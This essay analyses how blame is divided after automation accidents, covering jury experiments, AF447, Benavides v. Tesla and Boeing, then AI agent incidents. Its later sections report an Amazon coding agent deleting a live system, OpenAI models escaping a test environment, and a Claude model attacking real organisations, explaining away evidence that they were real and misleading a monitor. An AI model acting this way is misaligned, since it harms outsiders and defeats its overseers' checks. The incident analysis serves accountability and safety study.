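In the Path Model of Blame, developed by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, people first ask whether someone caused the harm and whether they meant to. If the harm was unintended, they ask whether that person had a duty to prevent it and was able to. Nguyen and colleagues had their mock jurors answer such questions about each party. The answers were good predictors of who would get more of the fault but poor predictors of how much. When the model ranked one party above another, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. Parties with identical answers received shares within ten points of each other only 37% of the time.

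On this model, an operator who had little chance to prevent an accident should receive little blame. Avery's results seem to contradict it, but participants may have overestimated what a person can do after a sudden handover. To test this, Avery repeated the bail experiment with 80 new people and told half of them about research on handovers. The average moved from 38 to 49, which is almost an even split. Avery told them bluntly that handovers set the recipient up for failure, so some may have given the answer they thought the researcher wanted. If the effect is real, however, some of the excess blame comes from a factual mistake that an expert witness could correct. It would also support Elish's judgement, because people would be withdrawing the blame by their own standards.

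Awad's participants blamed a machine less than its human partner although they rated the two as equally competent, so perceived ability cannot explain the difference. Avery suggests that people do not see a machine as capable of doing wrong. In the bail experiment, participants rated the judge's moral capacity at 63 out of 100 and the AI's at 18, and higher ratings were weakly associated with more fault. Judgements of right and wrong can also affect what people regard as a cause. Avery describes an experiment by Knobe and Fraser in which a professor and an assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and the pens run out. People say that the professor caused the shortage, because only assistants were allowed to take pens. Similarly, a machine with no moral duties might seem less of a cause than a person who failed to meet their duties.

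This cannot be the whole explanation, because people blamed a fully automated car as much as a lone human driver. Perhaps they are willing to blame a machine unless a person also did something wrong.

A small survey of professionals suggests that people can be blamed because of their duties even when they have little ability to act. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at one Japanese fire station about a self-driving ambulance whose crew would not need to touch the wheel or pedals. For a crash on a non-emergency trip, 21 held the crew most responsible, eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. The answers were similar for emergency trips. The 18 people who chose the crew for both kinds of trip gave it about 85% of the responsibility.

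A strong sense of professional duty probably explains these respondents' answers. A wish to blame someone else cannot, because they were judging people like themselves. However, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi did not say what had caused the crash, and staff elsewhere might answer differently. One respondent would refuse to use automated driving if drivers might be held responsible for its crashes.

### From short stories to juries

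Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers when driver and machine both err, and suggested that federal safety rules might be needed instead. They argued that their findings apply outside the laboratory, citing the reaction to a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. Press coverage focused on an unfounded rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but the coverage of one crash is weak support for a prediction about juries.

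A trial differs from these experiments in ways that could help either side. Participants read a paragraph or two describing who had done what, which the parties to a lawsuit often dispute. Like jurors, they knew that someone had been harmed, so hindsight bias probably affects both groups. But they did not have to reach agreement with anyone else, and no lawyer spent days showing them a company's internal e-mails. If evidence of a developer's negligence reduces blame on the user, as Carro and Lagnado found, a well-prepared plaintiff could do much better than Avery's results suggest.

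Nguyen and colleagues cite little research on real juries, and its findings are mixed. Valerie Hans found that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals, which should hurt manufacturers, but were also suspicious of injured people. Best and Donohue found that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on a victim in states where doing so would leave the victim with no compensation. This comparison between states cannot prove that the law caused the difference, but it suggests that jurors may consider the consequences of their verdict, which most of these experiments left out. In the best-known case so far, a Florida jury in 2025 put a third of the fault for a fatal Autopilot crash on Tesla and the rest on the driver, a split in the direction that Awad and colleagues predicted.

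The experiments may be a better guide to the first days after an accident, when most people know only a short version of events. But the participants had an advantage over newspaper readers, because the stories they were given described the machine's mistake as clearly as the human's. A closer test of Elish's idea would first tell participants only about the operator's mistake, reveal the design flaw later, and measure how much of the original blame remained.

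## How courts and prosecutors divide responsibility

Judges and juries have to decide whether somebody has proved a specific claim against a specific defendant, whereas volunteers in an experiment can divide blame as they like. Four kinds of claim are common after an accident with an automated control system.

| Claim or charge | Usual defendant | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|---|
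| Negligence | Operator | The operator took less care than a reasonable person would have, and this caused the harm. For a crime, the lapse usually has to be a gross one |
| Product liability | Manufacturer | The product had a defective design or lacked an adequate warning when it left the manufacturer, and this caused the harm |
| Corporate manslaughter | Company | The company's own negligence caused a death. Britain requires a gross failure in which senior managers played a substantial part, while in France ordinary negligence can be enough |
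| Fraud on a regulator | Company or employee | Someone deliberately deceived officials. Nobody needs to have been hurt |

In most US civil cases, the claimant only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, while prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

An operator's last act is often the easiest thing to prove, since it is usually the best-recorded part of an accident and the harm follows within seconds. Operators also tend to talk about what happened. After a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2019, the driver told the emergency dispatcher "I wasn't looking" before the police arrived. Design decisions are harder to prove because many people contribute to them years before the accident, and the company holds the documents. The operator's mistake also comes between the design decision and the harm, so the company can argue that the mistake was the real cause.

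A claim can fail even when the design is plainly bad, because the claimant must also prove that the flaw caused the accident. Suppose a flaw raises the rate of some type of accident from 10 to 18 per million hours. The flaw is then responsible for 8 of every 18 accidents, or 44%. In each lawsuit the manufacturer can argue that the accident would probably have happened anyway, and it would win all 18 if the court had only these rates to go on. Claimants therefore need evidence of what the system did in their own accident, and the manufacturer often controls that data.

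### Air France flight 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. Less than four hours later, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 a.m. UTC, the autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable airspeed readings.

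The co-pilot who took over pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, losing speed. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and lasted 54 seconds. The airspeed readings were wrong for less than a minute, but the crew never worked out that the aircraft had stalled. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half into the emergency, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute with its nose up. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing all 228 people on board.

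DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that French investigators found the crew had reacted incorrectly to the conflicting speeds, had not trained thoroughly for such faults and had communicated poorly. But the companies already knew the probes could fail. Air France's crews had been reporting similar losses of airspeed readings since May 2008, and the airline had started replacing the probes only weeks before the crash.

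The pilots were dead, so the criminal case was about whether the two companies had committed involuntary manslaughter. Investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, but an appeal court sent it to trial. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies. It found that they had made mistakes, but that nobody had proved the mistakes caused the crash. It still held them liable for damages. Prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges, but then appealed against the acquittal.

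On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus and called them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash (AFP, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, 2026). The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". She called the crash a disaster waiting to happen and said the companies could have avoided it if each had fully grasped how serious the failure was.

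Both courts thought the companies had made mistakes, but the appeal court reversed the earlier ruling on causation. The appeal court has the better argument. The pilots' confusion was a foreseeable result of losing their airspeed readings at night over an ocean without training for it, so their errors do not break the link between the companies' negligence and the deaths. The word "solely" is harder to defend, because crews on other Airbus flights had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and recovered, and pulling the nose up and holding it there was a serious error. The phrase is reasonable as a verdict on the two defendants, but it is as incomplete an account of what caused the crash as the headlines that blamed only the pilots.

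Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000. Together the fines come to less than €2,000 for each person who died. Airbus (2026) replied that the judgment contradicted the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal, and said it would appeal to the Court of Cassation. That court is France's highest for criminal cases, and it reviews points of law without rehearing the evidence. DW reported that Air France would appeal too.

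### Benavides v. Tesla

The French court had to find each company guilty or not guilty, but a Florida jury could assign each party a percentage of the fault for a fatal Tesla crash. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S near his home in Key Largo using Autopilot, which keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the crash. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and going 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it as the car approached a T-junction. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not warn him or apply the emergency brakes. It drove through the junction and pushed the Tahoe into two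 people. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

Much of the evidence favoured Tesla. McGee said he had known it was his job to watch for stop signs, and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, conceded that it would be speculative to say whether he would have used his phone without Autopilot.

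But McGee had also believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle, and Tesla had evidence that he was misusing the system. In three months of ownership he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shuts off because the driver is not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla's manual said the steering function was only for highways and other limited-access roads, but drivers could activate it on a two-lane country road. In 2017 the NTSB had asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, but Tesla did not respond.

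In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the harm at $129 million, and under Florida law a defendant pays only its own share:

$129,000,000 × 0.33 = $42,570,000

Benavides's estate would receive $19.5 million of this and Angulo $23.1 million, according to Insurance Journal. McGee had already settled with them separately.

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. In Florida, punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Against a carmaker, the standard is a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Judge Beth Bloom had let the jury consider punitive damages for three main reasons: the NTSB had warned Tesla, Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, and its public statements had arguably misrepresented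 the system's limits. The jurors did not have to explain their decision, so nobody knows which of these reasons persuaded them.

Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. After the trial, Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that McGee was the sole cause and that the jury should not have heard statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk. The complaint about Musk has some merit, since McGee said Musk's claims had not affected his decision to buy the car. But the statements were also evidence of what Tesla had told the public, which mattered for punitive damages. Judge Bloom refused Tesla's request in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

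### The appeal

Tesla took the case to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, 2026) and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, filed briefs on 9 July 2026 that set out the arguments for Tesla in detail.

In Florida, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk and leaving it out made the product unsafe. The plaintiffs named three missing features: a restriction to suitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The Chamber replies that none of these was standard in 2019, so buyers would not have expected them. Braking for objects outside the lane could also cause false alarms,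 which Uber's designers worried about too. The Chamber adds that Tesla might have been safer from lawsuits if it had offered no driver assistance.

The plaintiffs had told the trial court that Cadillac's Super Cruise system already refused to operate on unsuitable roads. That is a good answer on the road restriction but not on the braking. The Chamber also overstates McGee's part by claiming that he had overridden "every safety feature", since Autopilot was still steering and the two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency brakes. Tesla's best argument on liability is about causation, because a driver without Autopilot might also have reached for the phone. The plaintiffs reply that Autopilot made this much more likely by encouraging drivers to rely on it. Experiments on complacency make that plausible, but they cannot show what an individual driver would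 have done.

Tesla has a stronger case on punitive damages. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), about another Autopilot crash, a Florida appeal court refused to allow them because the system was state of the art and Tesla had warned drivers. Federal courts normally have to follow such state decisions. Bloom treated *Banner* as different because the plaintiff there had less evidence of what Tesla knew and was still trying to add a punitive damages claim. The Washington Legal Foundation answers that the two sides in *Banner* had already finished exchanging evidence.

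The amount is also in dispute. Florida normally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. The plaintiffs and Bloom applied this to the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. Tesla's supporters apply it to Tesla's own $42.57 million. They cite *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds* (2023), in which the Florida Supreme Court compared punitive damages with the compensation left after subtracting the victim's share of the fault. They also argue that the US Constitution permits no more than an equal amount when the compensation is already large. If the appeal court left the compensation alone, the possible results would be:

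| Decision on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld in full | $200.00 million | $242.57 million |
| Limited to three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Limited to the same amount as Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| Removed | None | $42.57 million |

The case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

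Few other Autopilot cases will show how juries divide the fault, because Tesla usually settles them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) that Tesla had settled one suit in September 2026 on confidential terms. The suit was over a car that hit a fire engine in California in 2023. The judge had found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a fraud claim to go ahead.

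### Boeing and Mark Forkner

US prosecutors handled Boeing differently. In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The charge concerned two of Boeing's technical pilots, who had misled the FAA group that decides how much training airline pilots need, and not MCAS's single sensor or its hazard rating. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay $2.5 billion. Airlines received $1.77 billion of this and the victims' families $500 million, while the fine was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the agreement. They also stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct.

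Fraud was easier to prove than a criminally negligent design because the evidence was in the pilots' own messages. In November 2016, after MCAS had activated at low speed in a simulator, Mark Forkner wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Two months later he still asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the table of differences from the previous 737. Prosecutors charged him in October 2021, arguing that he had hidden what he learned and so cheated the airlines that bought the aircraft. His lawyers said that the simulator had been malfunctioning, that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the redesign, and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him after less than two hours. He is the only individual to have stood trial over the crashes.

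The acquittal shows that the jury had a reasonable doubt, but it does not prove that Forkner was honest with the FAA. Still, he had not designed MCAS, rated its risk or decided to have it rely on one sensor. Like an operator's, his actions were recorded and easy to understand. Many more people had shaped the design, and none of them had left a message as quotable as his.

The case against the company lasted much longer. Later in 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor found that 346 people would not have died if Boeing had not deceived the FAA. In May 2024, four months after the door-panel accident, the Department of Justice decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper compliance programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the terms. In May 2025 prosecutors replaced the plea deal with a settlement under which Boeing would pay or invest $1.1 billion.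 O'Connor dismissed the case that November, writing that the settlement did not provide the accountability needed for safe flying but that he lacked the power to block it.

Boeing was more forthcoming in the civil courts. In November 2021 it accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 and agreed not to blame the pilots. The families gave up their claim to punitive damages. The NTSB was right that the crew's performance deserved investigation, but that performance did not affect who compensated these families.

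### Two laws that move responsibility

The courts in these cases applied existing law, but some lawmakers have preferred to decide in advance who is responsible. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a car before it may drive itself, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat, whom the act calls the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. If the car runs a red light, the authorities deal with the company. The user is still responsible for matters such as insurance, and must take over when the car signals them to.

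The protection ends when the time allowed for taking over runs out. The act requires that time to be long enough for the user to prepare, but much of the act's effect will depend on how long regulators make it. In Avery's experiments, people blamed drivers heavily even when the accident came moments after a handover. Setting a short period would repeat that mistake, because drivers could lose their legal protection before they were ready to take over.

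The act would not have protected McGee or Rafaela Vasquez. McGee was using Autopilot, which needs a driver who watches the road, and Vasquez was supervising a test car in Tempe. Users of partial automation, where complacency is most likely, keep the ordinary duties of a driver. But the act makes it an offence to market such a system in a way that could make drivers think it needs no supervision. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

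The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Injured people have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If they have a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. Manufacturers remain liable for flaws they introduce later through software updates.

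The directive also keeps an older European rule that a manufacturer's liability to a victim does not shrink because a third party was also at fault. Under that rule, on the Florida jury's findings in *Benavides*, Tesla would have owed Benavides's estate and Angulo the whole $129 million and would have had to pursue McGee for his share. The victims would not have depended on whether the driver could pay. The total would still have been lower than the Florida judgment because the directive does not provide for punitive damages, and European courts usually award much less for the same injury.

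The directive protects only individuals. Someone who loses private photographs because of a defective AI agent can claim compensation, but a company that loses its customer database has to rely on its contract with the supplier or on national law.

### Deterrence and silence

The usual argument for holding designers liable is that it makes them more careful. This is believable in some cases and not in others, because the sums vary so much. Airbus had revenue of about €69 billion in 2024, so it takes in the €225,000 at stake in the French case in less than two minutes. Any deterrent there has to come from damage to its reputation. A $243 million judgment, however, is large enough for a carmaker to weigh against the cost of a better driver-monitoring system.

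None of these legal cases fixed the flaw that led to it. European regulators ordered airlines to replace the A330's probes within months of the crash, almost 17 years before the conviction. Boeing had redesigned MCAS before prosecutors charged it, and Tesla's Autopilot recall came 20 months before the verdict. Any benefit would come in later products, if fear of legal consequences made designers more careful, but accidents prevented this way are hard to count.

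Fortune (2025) reported that carmakers fear juries will hold them liable even when drivers are reckless, and Tesla argued that the verdict would "chill innovation". The Washington Legal Foundation supports Tesla's argument with data linking driver assistance to fewer crashes. Those data also cover automatic braking and other aids, so they do not show that a system like Autopilot saves lives. Unpredictable punitive damages may well discourage useful products, but this is mainly a reason to limit the amount and only a weak reason to let a manufacturer pay nothing for a risk it knew about and could have reduced.

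A more serious worry is that prosecutions stop people from talking to safety investigators. In 2019 Forkner cited his right not to incriminate himself when he refused to hand over documents that prosecutors had subpoenaed. This worry is an argument for a just culture, in which people can report honest errors without punishment. It applies mostly to prosecutions of individuals, because an engineer has less to fear from a case against the company, although the company's lawyers may still advise the engineer to say little.

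Companies can withhold information too, as the *Benavides* lawsuit revealed. Tesla had denied that certain crash data existed, but an independent researcher recovered them, and the judge penalised the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla had a reason to withhold the data only because someone might sue, but without the lawsuit the victims could not have obtained them. The British act tries to address both problems by making it a crime for companies to withhold safety information, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured, and by creating inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame.

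## How AI developers explain failures of their own systems

After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing, the airlines and the investigating agencies contradicted one another. When an AI agent causes harm while doing work for its own developer, the same company may have trained the agent, set its permissions, run it and investigated the harm, so the company's account of the cause may be the only one.

The behaviour of an AI agent is also harder to trace to a decision. Boeing's managers chose to let MCAS move the stabiliser further, and House investigators could date that choice to March 2016. Nobody chooses what a language model will do in each situation. Its developer trains it on text and on practice tasks with rewards for success, then tests it to find out how it behaves, so there may be no decision behind a harmful tendency.

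No accident board has automatic access to the evidence when an AI system fails, so an outside group can establish what happened only if the developer lets it in. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated on site at OpenAI for six days without payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

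### Kiro and "user error"

In mid-December 2025 Cost Explorer, a tool Amazon's cloud customers use to track spending, stopped working in one region of mainland China. Two months later the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption had lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change the system. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. A senior employee told the Financial Times that Amazon had seen at least two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable".

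Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected its cloud business was entirely false. Amazon also said Kiro requests authorisation before acting unless the user changes that setting, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

Amazon did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment, and the Financial Times did not deny that the permissions were too broad. They disagree about which was the cause, and each explanation leads to a different repair. If the cause was one badly configured role, Amazon only needs to correct it and look for others like it. If the cause was Kiro's choice to delete the environment, Amazon should change how Kiro handles deletions, for example by making it ask before any step it cannot undo, whatever the engineer's permissions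 allow.

Amazon's response to the incidents implies a third explanation, that its earlier rules were part of the problem. According to the Financial Times, Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions, and the engineers in both incidents did not need the second person's approval that Amazon normally required. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, a change that only management could make.

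The user in Amazon's "user error" explanation was an Amazon engineer using the company's own tool on its own system under its own review rules, whereas the term usually means that a customer misused a product. Amazon has not said publicly who configured the role. It also sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to avoid mentioning AI in its explanation, though its anonymous critics may have had their own grievances.

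Amazon's best argument, that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, is true but doesn't account for how often it would happen. Few engineers with broad permissions would fix a fault by deleting a live system. A fair comparison would need the number of harmful changes per thousand changes made by agents and by people. Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures. The default request for authorisation is also weaker protection than it seems, because an engineer who has approved many harmless requests is prone to automation complacency.

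### Anthropic's two diagnoses

Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can hack before it releases them. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into a machine on a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden information. An outside firm, Irregular, built some of these test networks. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but the networks were connected to the internet because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding between the two companies.

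Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported that three of the company's models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found the cases by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. On 9 September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January, and changed the diagnosis. In the table below, "alignment failure" means that the model itself behaved in a way its developer did not want.

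| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure | Misaligned behaviour in a misconfigured environment |
| Why the models attacked real systems | They took them for part of the exercise, "arguably reasonably" | They explained away strong evidence that the systems were real, or took reckless actions to finish the task |
| Main evidence | The models' written reasoning | The same reasoning, plus replays, follow-up questions and analysis of the models' internal activity |
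| The one model that stopped by itself | A hopeful sign about newer models | Possibly luck, since it carried on in most replays |
| Main remedy | Sealed test networks, clearer instructions and monitoring | Those measures, plus changes to training and to tests before release |

The change was more gradual than it appears in the table. Anthropic had already written in July that one model, Claude Mythos 5, had gone to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described both a failure of operational security and two alignment issues.

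Anthropic based its July diagnosis on the models' written reasoning, which it took at face value. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that it had acted on a false belief. For the September assessment, researchers tested this conclusion by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the computer output from the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions.

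Another experiment is stronger evidence against the July account. Researchers replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to its most harmful plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model noted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test network stayed at about 45%. If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting it should have reduced the attacks.

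When one line of output was an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when placed immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when placed three turns earlier.

These results support the second diagnosis well, with some reservations. Anthropic used AI models to classify most of the answers, and in the longer replays a Claude model also simulated the computers under attack. The replies varied with the wording of the question. "Biased reasoning", Anthropic's name for one of the two problems, describes the behaviour more than it explains it. The company searched its training data and found no single root cause.

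A separate set of tests strengthens the case against the model. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 with internet access that it had deliberately switched on, so an accidental connection cannot explain the model's behaviour. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model took actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case it continued after learning that its targets were real, so its good response to a blunt statement in Anthropic's replays is less reassuring. The set-up also contributed, because faulty instructions had ruled out the intended solution. The institute had its own records and published its own analysis, so Anthropic was not the only investigator.

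### Who was responsible for the test

Calling the behaviour misaligned did not relieve Anthropic of responsibility, because Anthropic had trained the models, written their instructions, hired Irregular and removed the safeguards it normally adds to released models. Irregular had built the misconfigured networks and given one fictional target the same name as a real company's website. Anthropic did not single Irregular out for blame. It cited a "blameless postmortem culture" and said it would approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its own.

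This is a better starting point than "user error" because it focuses on what the company can change. But neither company has explained what the misunderstanding was or who was supposed to check the connection. Irregular said only that its own investigation was continuing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*.

The new rules for outside testers add several checks that had been missing. Testers must now verify before each evaluation that the network is sealed, confirm that the task is solvable, and watch the model as it works. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. If the model is told only that it has no access, and that turns out to be false, it has no instruction to follow. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of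 defence, the network's configuration.

Anthropic deserves credit for revising its account within six weeks and against its own interest. The international review of Chernobyl took about six years to do the same. However, first explanations tend to last. When the September assessment came out, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said that "The cause was not a model deciding to break out" and pointed to the misconfiguration, which was accurate but repeated the explanation from July.

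METR had meanwhile agreed to investigate all four incidents over eight weeks, with an option to extend. The agreement gave it access to records from outside the period of the incidents and allowed Anthropic's staff to share confidential information with it. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, so the September diagnosis of these incidents is still Anthropic's own.

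### Tracing a failure through the logs

An agent's log is hard to interpret even when it appears to record every action and the reasons for it, especially when several agents work together. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The researchers then asked language models to find both. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

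An investigator who guesses among four agents will be right a quarter of the time, so the first figure is less impressive than it looks. The second means that someone who followed the tool's advice would usually repair the wrong step. The models in that study are now old, and current ones probably do better, but a better model cannot fix a problem with the definition of a decisive step. Many failures, including Three Mile Island, could have been prevented by correcting any one of several steps, and treating the earliest as decisive is a convention.

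The log may also omit the decisive fault. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed 164 scholarly works along with practitioners' records and concluded that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system, for example in permissions, stored data or the way an interface presents work to a reviewer. In the Kiro case, a log of the agent's actions would show the deletion but probably not the earlier decision to let agents work without a second approval. An investigator with only the log could easily blame the agent or the engineer.

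Some logs are also unreliable. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined at OpenAI were spoofed. At Anthropic, researchers tested a new monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript and found that it would have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's first human investigators had reached much the same conclusion from that text.

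### *Unsafe at any AUC*

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that these failures should not have surprised anyone, because AI organisations are repeating six mistakes that safety researchers have long known from other industries. According to the paper, these organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over caution, work in a permanent rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and leave hard decisions to operators who then take the blame. The title adapts Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which objected to blaming car crashes on drivers alone. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for a model's accuracy.

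The two cases fit much of this. Amazon left the decision about a live system to one engineer and later blamed the user. Anthropic found in spring 2026 that it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and that human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms. It suspects that flawed tasks, which can reward a model for cheating, contributed to the July incidents. But Anthropic stopped all other changes to the tasks for about a month to repair them, which a company in a permanent rush would be unlikely to do.

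Kroll and colleagues point out that the technology industry already has a good model in its own practice of site reliability engineering, which keeps large online services running. Its main instrument is the error budget. Suppose that managers promise that a service will be available 99.9% of the time. Over 30 days, that allows:

30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 ≈ 43 minutes of downtime

Once the service has used up its 43 minutes of downtime for the month, the engineers may delay new features until it is reliable again. A 13-hour interruption like the one in December 2025 would use up about 18 months' allowance. The arrangement works because managers accept the limit before they know which launch it will delay. Kroll and colleagues concede that it also depends on the company's self-interest, because downtime directly costs it money. Harm to outsiders, such as the organisations that the Claude models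 entered, may cost it much less.

Their account of past accidents is less reliable than their advice. They write that investigators of Chernobyl found no deviation from procedure, but the revised international findings still included a serious violation by the operators. They also say that automation had made the safety driver in Tempe complacent, without mentioning that she was streaming a television show. They are right that organisations push blame onto operators, but this can be true even when the operators are also at fault.

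The comparison with older industries also has limits. Kroll and colleagues treat alignment as work on a component, necessary but not enough to make the whole system safe. They are right about the misconfigured network, which better training would not have fixed. But a capable agent pursuing a task may look for a way around the other safeguards, which a valve or a sensor does not do. Mythos 5's reasoning could mislead the monitor that was supposed to catch it. When one part of a system can defeat the others, its behaviour matters more than that of a single part in a power station.

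AI investigators have a major advantage over aviation investigators because they can repeat the events they are studying. Anthropic could rerun the same model from the same moment many times, whereas nobody could put the Lion Air pilots back in their cockpit and change one instrument. But AI investigators have to work faster, because an investigation as slow as those in aviation would describe a model that few people still used. By September Anthropic had newer models, which took harmful actions in about 30% of runs in a simulated version of the test, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

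### Outside review

Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The report includes a review of this assessment written by Claude, which is Anthropic's own model and so not an independent critic. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tentatively agreed that the risk had been low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them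 think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

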